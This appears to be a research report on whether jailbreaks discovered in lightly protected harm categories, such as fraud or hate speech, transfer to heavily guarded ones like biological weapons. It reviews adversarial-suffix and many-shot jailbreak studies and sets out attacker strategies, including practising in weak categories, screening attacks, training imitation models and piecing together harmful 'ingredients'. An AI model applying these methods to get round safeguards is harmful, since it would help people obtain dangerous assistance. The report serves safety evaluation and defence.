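# Do Weak Spots in One Harm Category Give Attackers Leverage over Safety in Others?

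## Uneven safeguards and what it means for a weakness to spread

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, and some of those answers could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore build in safeguards against misuse, but they protect against some harms more than others. The leading models have several layers of protection against requests for help with a biological weapon, but may have only one against requests for a fraudulent email or a piece of hate speech. Biological weapons, fraud and hate speech are examples of harm categories, which are classes of harmful request that a developer or test designer treats together.

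Weak safeguards against fraud are a problem for fraud victims, but it is less obvious whether they also weaken the safeguards against biological weapons. If a weakness stays in the category where an attacker found it, a developer can reasonably put most of its effort into the gravest categories and tolerate some failures elsewhere. But if the weakness spreads, attackers can use the neglected categories as an easier way to attack the guarded ones.

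### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Refusal comes mostly from a later stage, post-training, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in a "constitution", a written statement of how the model should behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI says this reasoning helps the model follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get round them.

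Developers also train their models on attacks. OpenAI uses automated attackers to write prompts that draw harmful answers out of its models, then trains the models on some of the results. It tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of such prompts, half of which came from an attacker whose output had not been used in training, to see whether resistance carried over to unfamiliar prompts.

All this gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics to look up, and that tendency can fail when a request arrives in an unusual form. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks place the request inside a role-play, a ready-made template or a structured format. Those families had the highest average success in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of many systems. The usual measure is the attack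 success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains the harmful help.

Refusal training changes the same parameters that produce the model's answers on every subject. It is therefore a shared layer of protection that covers all harm categories at once.

### Classifiers for some categories only

A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company makes one for biology. It writes rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and for the latest version it asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then turns the rules into training examples and trains a smaller AI system on them. When this classifier flags something, the user's request goes instead to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological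 ability than Fable 5.

Deciding which biology questions to block is hard because much dangerous biology is also ordinary medicine. Anthropic's example is captopril, a high blood pressure drug whose developers had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic first blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5, then narrowed the rules. In its own tests, the August 2026 revision cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

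Each classifier needs its own rules and training data, and it blocks some legitimate requests. These drawbacks help explain why developers build classifiers for only a few categories. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) listed three areas that its new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor. Fraud and hate speech were not on the list. A dedicated safeguard is one that, like these classifiers, protects only against particular categories of harm.

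Anthropic's products show how separable the two layers are. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters but different dedicated safeguards. For customers it has vetted, Anthropic relaxes the biology or cybersecurity safeguards, one domain at a time, without changing the underlying refusal training.

### How large the gap is

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests the safeguards of the leading developers. On one model, its team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak biological misuse requests within the protected scope and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, a thirtyfold difference (Xander Davies, *State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). In this report, a strong category is one where finding a jailbreak takes a lot of effort, and a weak category is one where it takes little effort on the same model.

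Davies gave the talk at the San Diego Alignment Workshop on December 2, 2025. The research organisation FAR.AI, which hosted the workshop, dated the transcript December 1, but its event summary, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), lists Davies among the speakers on the second day of a meeting held on December 1 and 2. FAR.AI's dates seem to run a day early, because the workshop's opening remarks are dated November 30.

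Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The figures are for specialists who had been attacking models for two years, and a novice would take far longer. A jailbreak also counted only if it was a recipe that kept yielding accurate harmful information over many exchanges. These figures are separate from the 10 minutes and more than 7 hours cited in the same talk, which compare two models, released six months apart, on biological misuse alone.

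Davies attributes the gap to companies' "dedicated investment" in safeguards against a subset of misuse requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later the same month, describes the same gap and gives two more reasons for it. Some components, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category and leave the others much more accessible. A category with few innocent uses is also easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025) said that the new safeguards are "very narrowly targeted" and that jailbreaking a model in most domains is still trivial.

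Dedicated safeguards are probably not the whole explanation, since the shared layer is itself uneven. In the MLCommons tests without any jailbreak, systems gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of prompts about violent crime and 20.31% of prompts about sexual content. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that models resisted attack better in categories involving direct threats to human life, and suggests that safety training may make models more robust in some categories than in others. The layer is shared only in the sense that one body of training covers every category, and the protection it gives can vary between them.

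Davies' figures are for a 2025 model, and developers have since added protection, notably for cybersecurity. Safeguards still differ widely between developers, even in the guarded domains. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. An attacker could break the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

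### Transfer between models, requests and categories

Researchers use "transfer" for several different things, but often they mean that a jailbreak found on one model also works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that this kind of transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the original model and how similarly the two models represent the same text internally. An attacker can exploit this by practising on a model that nobody is watching, but the harm category can stay the same.

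A jailbreak can also transfer between requests in one category. For example, an attacker finds a framing that obtains one piece of forbidden information about biology, then reuses that framing to get the next. Most cases of serious misuse would need this kind of transfer, because a harmful project involves many questions.

This report concerns cross-category transfer, in which a jailbreak found in one harm category also works in another on the same model. Evidence for other kinds of transfer does not establish this one. For example, a prompt that gets ten models to help with fraud may not get any of them to help with biological weapons.

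The phrase "universal jailbreak" can cause the same confusion. It means one technique that works on most harmful requests in a stated range, but the range differs between sources. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* defines universal jailbreaks as techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories". The institute's full report also uses the term for attacks that it aimed at biological misuse and measured in that category. Anthropic's definition is wider still and covers any prompt, script or software harness that lets a user use a model as if it had no safeguards. A universal jailbreak over biological requests therefore shows that an attack generalises within biology, but not whether it also works for fraud or began there.

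### Four routes from a weak category to a strong one

An attacker's simplest option is to take a prompt that works for fraud, swap in a request about a biological weapon, and send it again. This can work when both categories rely on refusal training. If the biological weapons category also has a classifier, the prompt has to get past that too, and its success on fraud doesn't show that it can.

An attacker can also use a weak category for practice, even though the final prompt may look nothing like the early ones. If a model gives way in ten minutes, the attacker quickly learns which framings weaken its refusals and can apply that knowledge to the harder target. Failed attempts may also be less risky in a weak category. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some safeguards aim to detect and ban malicious users, and an account that sends hundreds of prompts about pathogens is presumably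 more likely to be banned than one that sends hundreds about insults. But the attacker learns only about the safeguards that are active in the practice category. An attacker who practises on hate speech learns about the model's refusal training, but little or nothing about a classifier that screens for biology.

On the third route, the attacker uses compliance in one category to change how the model behaves in others. This can happen within a conversation, where the model's earlier answers become part of the text it responds to. It can also happen through further training, which spreads the weakness by changing the model itself, not by reusing a prompt from one category in another. The attacker needs a way to alter the model's parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can alter them, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train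 it further on their own examples.

The last route avoids the strong category's safeguards. The attacker asks for things that are lightly protected or look innocent, then uses the answers to build something the model would have refused to provide whole. No jailbreak occurs in the strong category, so a developer who counts jailbreaks there would see nothing wrong.

A fix for one route may do little about another. For instance, better refusal training in the weak categories would hinder reuse and practice, but it would hardly affect ingredients that the model is right to give to most people who ask.

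### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio helps measure reuse and the part of practice that involves sorting good attacks from bad. It is the chance that an attack works in category B given that it worked in category A, divided by its overall chance of working in B. A ratio of 1 means that success in A doesn't help predict success in B. A ratio below 1 means that attacks that work in A do worse than average in B.

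Suppose an attacker has 200 attacks, each a technique that can be used with any harmful request. Of these, 80 work in category A, which has weak safeguards, 10 work in category B, which has strong ones, and 8 work in both. An attack picked at random from all 200 has a 5% chance of working in B (10 of 200), while one picked from those that work in A has a 10% chance (8 of 80). The transfer ratio is 10% divided by 5%, or 2.

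An attacker who goes straight to B needs 20 tries per success on average. One who first screens attacks in A, and tries only those that worked there in B, needs 10 tries in B. But only 40% of attacks work in A, so finding those 10 takes 25 tries there. Screening therefore replaces 10 tries in B with 25 in A, which helps the attacker only if a try in A takes less than 0.4 times the effort of a try in B.

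The same reasoning gives a general rule. If r is the transfer ratio and p is the share of attacks that work in A, screening divides the number of tries in B by r, but each remaining try in B requires 1/p tries in A. Screening breaks even when a try in A costs (r − 1) × p times as much as a try in B. With r = 2 and p = 0.4, this is again 0.4.

Screening at a ratio of 2 can save at most half the tries in B, even if tries in A take no effort. If the 5 hours in Davies' example shrank in proportion to the number of tries, they would fall to two and a half at best. That would give attackers real leverage, but the attack would still take fifteen times as long as in the other categories.

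A very weak category is also less useful for sorting attacks than one of moderate difficulty. The ratio cannot exceed 1/p, because no attack has more than a 100% chance of working in A. In the example the ceiling is 2.5, which the attacker would reach if all 10 attacks that work in B also worked in A. If 90% of attacks worked in A, the ceiling would be about 1.1, and success in A would barely help the attacker predict success in B.

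The ratio is also symmetrical. Of the 10 attacks that work in B, 8 work in A, which is 80% against a base rate of 40%, so the ratio is again 2. It measures how much the successes overlap. This overlap gives an attacker leverage when one category takes less effort to attack than the other.

Any measured ratio is unstable because few attacks succeed in a strong category. In the example, one more or one fewer overlapping attack would change the ratio to 2.25 or 1.75. The calculation also assumes a fixed set of attacks, so it leaves out what happens when the attacker studies the results in A and writes better attacks. Such learning may well be the larger benefit of a practice ground. The ratio does not apply to ingredients, because in that case the attacker never makes an attempt in B.

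### When a strong attack works everywhere

A high transfer ratio does not show that the weak category helped anyone. Some attacks are simply better than others, and a good one may work in many categories for reasons that have nothing to do with where its inventor started. The numbers in the example could have come about like this:

| Attacks | Number | Work in A | Work in B | Work in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
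| Strong | 20 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Ordinary | 180 | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 10 | 8 |

Among the ordinary attacks, 1 in 60 works in B, and the rate is the same for those that also work in A. Every strong attack works in A, so success in A doesn't help predict which strong attacks will work in B. The transfer ratio is therefore 1 within each group, but it is 2 when the groups are combined.

Screening attacks in category A would still help an attacker who cannot tell strong attacks from ordinary ones, provided each try takes little enough effort. But any other test of strength, such as trying the attacks on a different model, might identify the strong ones too. If the developer blocked every attack in A, the attacker would lose only a convenient filter, and all 10 attacks that work in B would still work. If people could only have invented those attacks by practising in A, however, hardening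 A would have kept some of them from being invented.

There is some reason to think that an attack's strength matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues found that it helps predict transfer between models, though they did not examine harm categories. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* does report results by hazard. Without attacks, the highest unsafe-response rate it reports for a hazard was thirteen times the lowest. Under attack, the rates ranged only from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property, as one would expect if capable attacks weaken refusals in general. However, these are averages over many attacks and systems, and similar averages in two categories do not prove that the same attacks succeeded in both. The attacks also did not raise the rate in every category, since the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

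A related mistake is to assume that an attack transfers between harm categories because the same models are weak in both. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses models' behaviour in one harm category to predict attack success rates in others. Among its 11 harmful categories, adult content was the best predictor and cybercrime intrusion the worst. Such predictions are useful for testing models in fewer categories. But models that are vulnerable in one category could tend to be vulnerable in another even if different attacks succeed in each.

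An experimenter would have to vary attackers' access to the weak category to isolate its contribution. Two groups could attack the same strong category with the same budget, with only one group allowed to practise in the weak category first. The difference in their success rates would directly measure the leverage, including the effect of anything that group learned from practising.

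## Adversarial suffixes optimised on many harmful requests

Automated attacks make it easier to test whether practice in a weak category helps an attacker in others, which is hard to test with people because they bring experience from elsewhere. A program can build an attack from a chosen set of harmful requests, and researchers can then try that attack on requests the program never used. The methods grew out of earlier work on image recognition.

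### Fragile features in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "ship". Small changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial examples often fool other classifiers too, even ones with a different design that learned from different pictures. This is called adversarial transferability.

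Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced both effects to the features classifiers learn. They treat a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, and the correct label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)], its average agreement with the label, is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Ordinary training favours any useful feature, robust or not, so classifiers learn to rely on patterns that predict well but are easy to disturb. Two classifiers that learn from similar pictures will probably find some of the same fragile patterns, and a change that disturbs them will fool both.

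To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture slightly so that an existing classifier put it in a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the picture with that class, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still got 63.3% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned mostly from the fragile patterns, since only those matched the labels. In a related experiment with five classifier designs, those that learned best from such mislabelled pictures were also the ones that adversarial examples fooled most often.

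Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this was the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of parameters and don't directly use fragile features. Attacks on them would presumably transfer less.

The reasoning from the image research also suggests when a jailbreak should transfer between harm categories, though that research did not study them. A model uses the same parameters for every category, so transfer should depend on whether its refusals in both categories rely on the same fragile cues. If they do, an attack that disrupts those cues for fraud should also work for biological weapons, but it may fail if refusals about pathogens rely on something extra.

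### From universal triggers to jailbreaks

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the idea to language. They searched for short strings that cause a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, their triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence does follow. Other triggers made GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text in contexts unrelated to race. In every task the researchers tried, the triggers also worked on models other than the one they were made for.

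Those models had no refusal training to overcome. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of attack on models that did. They added a suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text, to the end of a harmful request. They searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, rather than one that would produce a particular harmful answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on.

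In outline, suppose there are n training requests x₁ to xₙ, each with its own compliant opening y₁ to yₙ. The attacker wants the one suffix s that maximises

log p(y₁ | x₁, s) + log p(y₂ | x₂, s) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ, s)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s) is the probability that the model begins its answer with yᵢ after reading request xᵢ followed by s. Nothing in the sum refers to a harm category. A suffix scores well by making agreement more likely whatever the subject, so the objective itself favours strings that generalise.

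Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, an open model that is easy to jailbreak, the suffix worked on all 25 training requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is harder, the figures were 88% and 84%.

They also built suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones, using 388 requests. An attack counted as successful if any of several suffixes got the model to comply. It succeeded on 86.6% of requests for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of these models complied with more than 8% of the requests. All four are 2023 systems that their developers have since replaced, so the figures are not a guide to current products.

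### What the held-out requests could show

Success on new requests shows that a suffix is not tied to the wording of the requests it was optimised on. It doesn't show that an attack from one harm category works in another, because the training requests and the new ones both mixed categories. All of them came from AdvBench, a benchmark designed by Zou and colleagues, whose themes range from profanity and discrimination to misinformation and cybercrime. If the 25 training requests included some about cybercrime, then success on a new cybercrime request isn't transfer between categories.

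Averages can also hide a category where the attack fails. On Llama-2 the suffix failed on 16 of the 100 new requests, which could in principle have been all the requests of one kind. On Vicuna it failed on only two, so it must have succeeded at least once in every category that contained more than two requests. A single string can therefore work in nearly all the categories of a weakly protected model. But these results don't show whether a string built only on misinformation requests, for example, would have done as well, which is what an attacker who practises in a weak category needs to know.

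Zou and colleagues also noted that models could still hesitate over requests "involving extreme harms", even with a suffix, which hints that the most serious requests were harder to get through. One of the researchers then reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them through. The suffix had not removed these refusals, but it had weakened them enough for quick rewording to overcome most of them.

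Later work found that a suffix's success depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found that suffixes built on one model did not reliably work on others. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with a suffix built on the model itself. Models trained only on example answers were far more vulnerable, and most suffixes built on them also worked on new unsafe requests from five different domains.

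### Suffixes from one category, tried in others

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, ran a more direct test. They took 15 suffixes, each optimised on a single request from one of five harm categories. They added each suffix to 29 other requests from six categories and sent the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B, the most vulnerable of the five open models in their study. Overall, 51.3% of the attempts succeeded.

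The paper concludes that suffixes carry a general signal to comply and not one specific to a category. As evidence it points out that suffixes from cybercrime worked on 79% of requests about illegal activities but on only 48% of requests about cybercrime itself. However, this compares an easy target with a hard one. It is fairer to hold the target fixed and vary where the suffix came from:

| Category of the target request | Success of suffixes from the same category | Success of suffixes from each other category |
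|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 48% | 21% to 43% |
| Cybercrime | 48% | 29% to 39% |
| General harm | 33% | 0% to 67% |
| Illegal activities | 78% | 54% to 79% |
| Misinformation | 100% | 67% to 100% |
| Harassment | no suffixes built | 45% to 60% |

In this comparison, suffixes optimised on the same category did best for chemical and biological requests and for cybercrime, the two categories that matter most here. Suffixes from other categories succeeded on an average of about 33% of chemical and biological requests, roughly two-thirds of the rate for suffixes optimised on those requests, so most of an attack's effectiveness seems to have transferred between categories.

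Misinformation was the easiest target, but suffixes optimised on it succeeded least often on chemical and biological requests (21%) and on cybercrime requests (29%). In this small test, the weakest category was therefore the worst one for building attacks on the stronger ones, although a 21% success rate would still be enough for many attackers.

These differences are too uncertain to rely on. Each pairing of categories had only about 15 attempts on average, and each category supplied about three suffixes, so one unusually good or bad suffix could account for a gap. An automated judge scored the answers, and a lightly protected model may comply with some requests without any suffix. The figures also aren't transfer ratios, because they group suffixes by the category they were built on, whether or not they worked there. Most importantly, Mistral-7B had no dedicated safeguard for chemistry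 or biology in this test, so its strong categories were only moderately strong.

Two defences provide indirect evidence that attacks in different categories have something in common. Wertheizer and colleagues' AnchorRep retrains a model so that its internal representation of harmful requests differs from that of another model. The training used 30 harmful requests and no attacks, yet it cut the success rate of the suffixes on Mistral-7B from 51.3% to 1.8%, with similar protection within and across categories. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a defence for a model that reads images and text. The researchers built it from jailbreaks in one of five harm categories at a time, and each version substantially reduced attack success in the other four, though unevenly. With the version built from self-harm examples, attacks still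 succeeded 3.8% of the time on animal harm and 24.6% of the time on financial harm.

### Why some suffixes work so widely

If harm categories were the main limit on where a suffix works, a suffix should work best on requests similar to the one it was optimised on. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each model, they optimised 100 suffixes on each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model.

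Similarity of meaning helped only a little. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of success by between 4% and 92%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity, but similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in outcomes. When the statistical model also accounted for differences between individual requests and between individual suffixes, it explained between 61% and 79%. Many different suffixes worked on some of the requests, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was optimised for and still succeed on others.

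This looks a lot like the earlier example of strong and ordinary attacks, in which a few good attacks work in many places wherever they came from. Ball and colleagues found that two things predicted success much better than meaning did: how strongly the request alone triggers the model's internal refusal signal, and how far the suffix pushes the model away from that signal. However, the evidence about categories is indirect, because two requests in the same harm category can differ a good deal in meaning, and Ball and colleagues did not compare success within and across categories.

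Suffixes also vary greatly in how many requests they work on. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes, each built from a single request on Google's small Gemma2 model, against 741 harmful requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, or about 15, so suffixes usually generalise beyond their own request, though 2% is far from universal. The paper links the broadest suffixes to an unusually strong influence on the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text affects the answer.

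A suffix that closely fits one request may work on fewer others. Wertheizer and colleagues found that suffixes that fitted their own request poorly succeeded on 71.3% of other requests, against 46.3% for those that fitted it well. The broadest suffix came from a cybercrime request about attacking a database and worked on 27 of the 29 other requests, but most of the 15 suffixes worked on far fewer.

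### Transfer between models

Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests on 20 open-weight models to study how transfer between models relates to a jailbreak's strength and the models' similarity. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score over ten answers from one model. That strength predicted success on a second model better when the two models were more alike, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer.

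They then tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. In three pairs of models, they trained one to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. This made the two models more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the original. An attacker can make such a copy without getting any harmful answers from the original. A developer could therefore harden a model against fraud and hate speech requests and still leave attackers free to develop jailbreaks for biological requests on an imitation.

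Similarity between models predicts suffix transfer less reliably when the models come from different families. Wertheizer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between similarity and suffix transfer within families, but −0.34 across families. They measured similarity differently from Angell and colleagues and used only one type of attack, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The harm category can matter even when the attack only moves between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) tries to use transfer for defence. A small model drafts several answers to each prompt, and a classifier checks the drafts before the prompt reaches the large model. If a jailbreak built for the large model also works on the small one, the classifier can detect it from the harmful drafts.

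Transfer rates from large models to small ones differed by type of request. They often exceeded 60% for hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, but were generally lower for cyberbullying, illegal drug use and fraud. The pattern also varied with the large model used. Violence prompts built on two of the large models transferred to certain small models 70% to 90% of the time, but those built on a third often transferred to the same small models less than 20% of the time. The study used only 50 underlying requests across seven categories. The rate also counted only attacks that worked on both models, so a low figure could mean that the attack had already failed on the large one. The study did not test transfer between categories, but its results suggest that an average over all categories can be misleading.

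Some attacks work on many kinds of requests but barely transfer to other models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to jailbreak models that read both pictures and text, and tested more than 40 such models. An image always worked on the model it was optimised against, drawing out harmful answers to a wide variety of requests. It had little or no effect on other models, even when it was optimised against eight models at once. The researchers got strong transfer only when they optimised an image against eight models that were nearly identical to the target.

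A jailbreak can therefore work across many requests without working across many models, or the reverse. Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that transferable image jailbreaks do not exist. Their result covers one type of attack on the open models of 2024, and whether it holds for newer models is best treated as unsettled.

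## Long prompts filled with examples from other topics

Many-shot jailbreaking needs only a long prompt in ordinary language, unlike an adversarial suffix, which a program has to search for. The attacker writes an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the question they want answered. The model tends to continue the pattern. Since the attacker chooses the examples, researchers can use the method to test whether examples of compliance in some harm categories weaken refusals in another.

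*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that the attack worked on prominent models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. The attack became practical during 2023, when developers increased the amount of text a model could read at once from a long essay to several novels.

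The researchers used a model without safety training to write thousands of harmful questions and answers. In their basic test, the examples came from the same harm category as the final question. Claude 2.0 almost never complied after eight examples, but it often did after 205:

| Number of examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
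| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

average of −log p = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and p is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. A lower −log p means a more successful attack. C reflects the model's initial resistance, α is how fast that resistance falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the resistance that would remain no matter how long the prompt became.

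With invented values of K = 0 and α = 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves −log p. A harmful answer with a 1% chance would have a 10% chance after one quadrupling and 32% after two.

The value of α was similar in all four harm categories, despite their very different content. Harmless tasks such as trivia questions also followed power laws. This suggests that the attack relies on a general learning ability, which developers can't easily remove without making the model less useful. In the model family the researchers compared, larger models also learned faster from the examples.

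### When the examples come from other topics

An attacker who wants a model's help with a biological weapon can't easily write hundreds of convincing example answers about biological weapons, and one who could would have little need of the model. Anil and colleagues therefore tested examples on different topics from the final question.

In the main experiment, the final question always concerned deception, a category that includes disinformation campaigns and fake reviews. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it did with deception examples.

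The researchers then repeated the broad version with each of the four categories as the target, leaving that category out of the examples. The attack became less effective in most categories, but success still rose steadily with the number of examples. The paper plots these results as curves without listing the values, so the size of the drop is less clear than the matched results above.

The broad version is good evidence of transfer between categories, because the model saw no example from the target category. The failure of the narrow version is just as important, because it suggests that an attacker with examples from only one category may gain nothing in another.

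But that failure was seen in only one pair of categories, and discrimination may be an unusual source of examples. The paper's sample question on discrimination asks for a prejudiced argument, while its samples from other categories ask how to do something. The examples may have failed because they showed the wrong kind of answer, rather than because they all came from one category. A test with examples from a different single category, such as fraud, would help separate these explanations. The four categories did not include biological weapons, and the paper describes no dedicated safeguard on Claude 2.0, so the experiment is best read as a test of refusal training.

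Part of the team ran a separate check on 200 requests in six categories from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier method tested on Claude 2.0. Taking every example from the target request's category helped, especially when there were few examples, but it "neither makes nor breaks the attack". The check may understate the value of matching categories, because HarmBench has too few requests per category, so the researchers had to repeat some.

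These attacks did not rely on the target model's own weak categories, because another model had written the examples. Even if Claude 2.0 had refused every question about discrimination, the attacker would have had just as many examples. Weak categories could matter more where users can't insert invented answers, as in the ChatGPT and Claude chat applications at the time. There, an attacker might have to collect real answers from the model first, and would presumably start with the categories it refuses least. The experiments did not test this version of the attack.

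### Examples chosen to suit the target

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, asked whether some topics make better examples than others. They sorted harmful examples into 12 topics and used an automated search for the mix of topics that worked best on a given model for each type of target request.

Tuning the mix of topics was one of three changes they made to the attack, and they measured its effect separately on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. With 64 examples, using the tuned mix instead of choosing topics at random raised the success rate from 43.0% to 47.3% on HarmBench and from 45.0% to 53.3% on AdvBench. Across all the prompt lengths they compared, the gain was 4 to 6 percentage points on HarmBench and 6 to 11 on AdvBench.

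This is consistent with transfer between topics, because a mix that suits the target need not come from the target's own topic. The best mixes drew on several topics, and the search often selected examples about regulated goods and sexual content. HarmBench has no category devoted to sexual content, so the examples on that topic came largely from outside the target's category.

Examples from random topics were between three-quarters and nine-tenths as successful as the tuned mix, so the difference is one of degree. However, the random examples could include the target's own topic, so only the experiment by Anil and colleagues shows what happens when that topic is left out. Ma and colleagues also reported averages over many kinds of request, and the choice of examples could matter more for the requests that models are most strongly protected against.

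### Examples as evidence

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to explain why variety helps. The paper treats the model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode. Before the model reads any examples, the harmful mode has a small probability λ. Each harmful example raises the probability of the harmful mode, and each safe example, such as a refusal, lowers it.

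The calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, because separate pieces of evidence then simply add up:

L = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + H − S − R

H is the total evidence from the harmful examples, S is the total from the safe ones, and R is a deduction for redundancy among the harmful examples. R has a term for each pair of them, which is larger when both come from the same or similar categories. The probability of the harmful mode is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), and the chance of a harmful answer rises in proportion to this probability.

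Here is a calculation with invented numbers. Let λ be 1%, which gives starting log-odds of −4.6. The attacker's prompt contains no safe examples and eight harmful ones worth 0.8 each, so H is 6.4. Each pair of examples from the same category subtracts 0.1, and pairs from different categories subtract nothing.

| Source of the eight examples | Pairs from the same category | L | Probability of the harmful mode |
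|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 28 | −4.6 + 6.4 − 2.8 = −1.0 | 27% |
| Four categories, two from each | 4 | −4.6 + 6.4 − 0.4 = 1.4 | 80% |
| Eight categories, one from each | 0 | −4.6 + 6.4 = 1.8 | 86% |

The same numbers suggest why safety training may only delay the attack. If more training cut λ from 1% to 0.01%, L would fall by another 4.6, but about six more examples from new categories would offset that drop.

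To test the effect of variety, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models eight harmful examples drawn from one, two, four or eight categories. On every model, attacks succeeded more often as the number of categories increased. With text examples, the success rate rose from 26.2% to 41.9% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 27.5% to 43.7% on Google's Gemini 3.5. Without any examples, the rates were 10.8% and 19.3%, so even examples from a single category helped the attacker.

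These results fit the redundancy explanation but don't establish it, because a wider range of categories is also more likely to include the target's own. The examples also contained adversarial perturbations, which are small changes meant to strengthen the attack, so this was not a test of plain many-shot jailbreaking.

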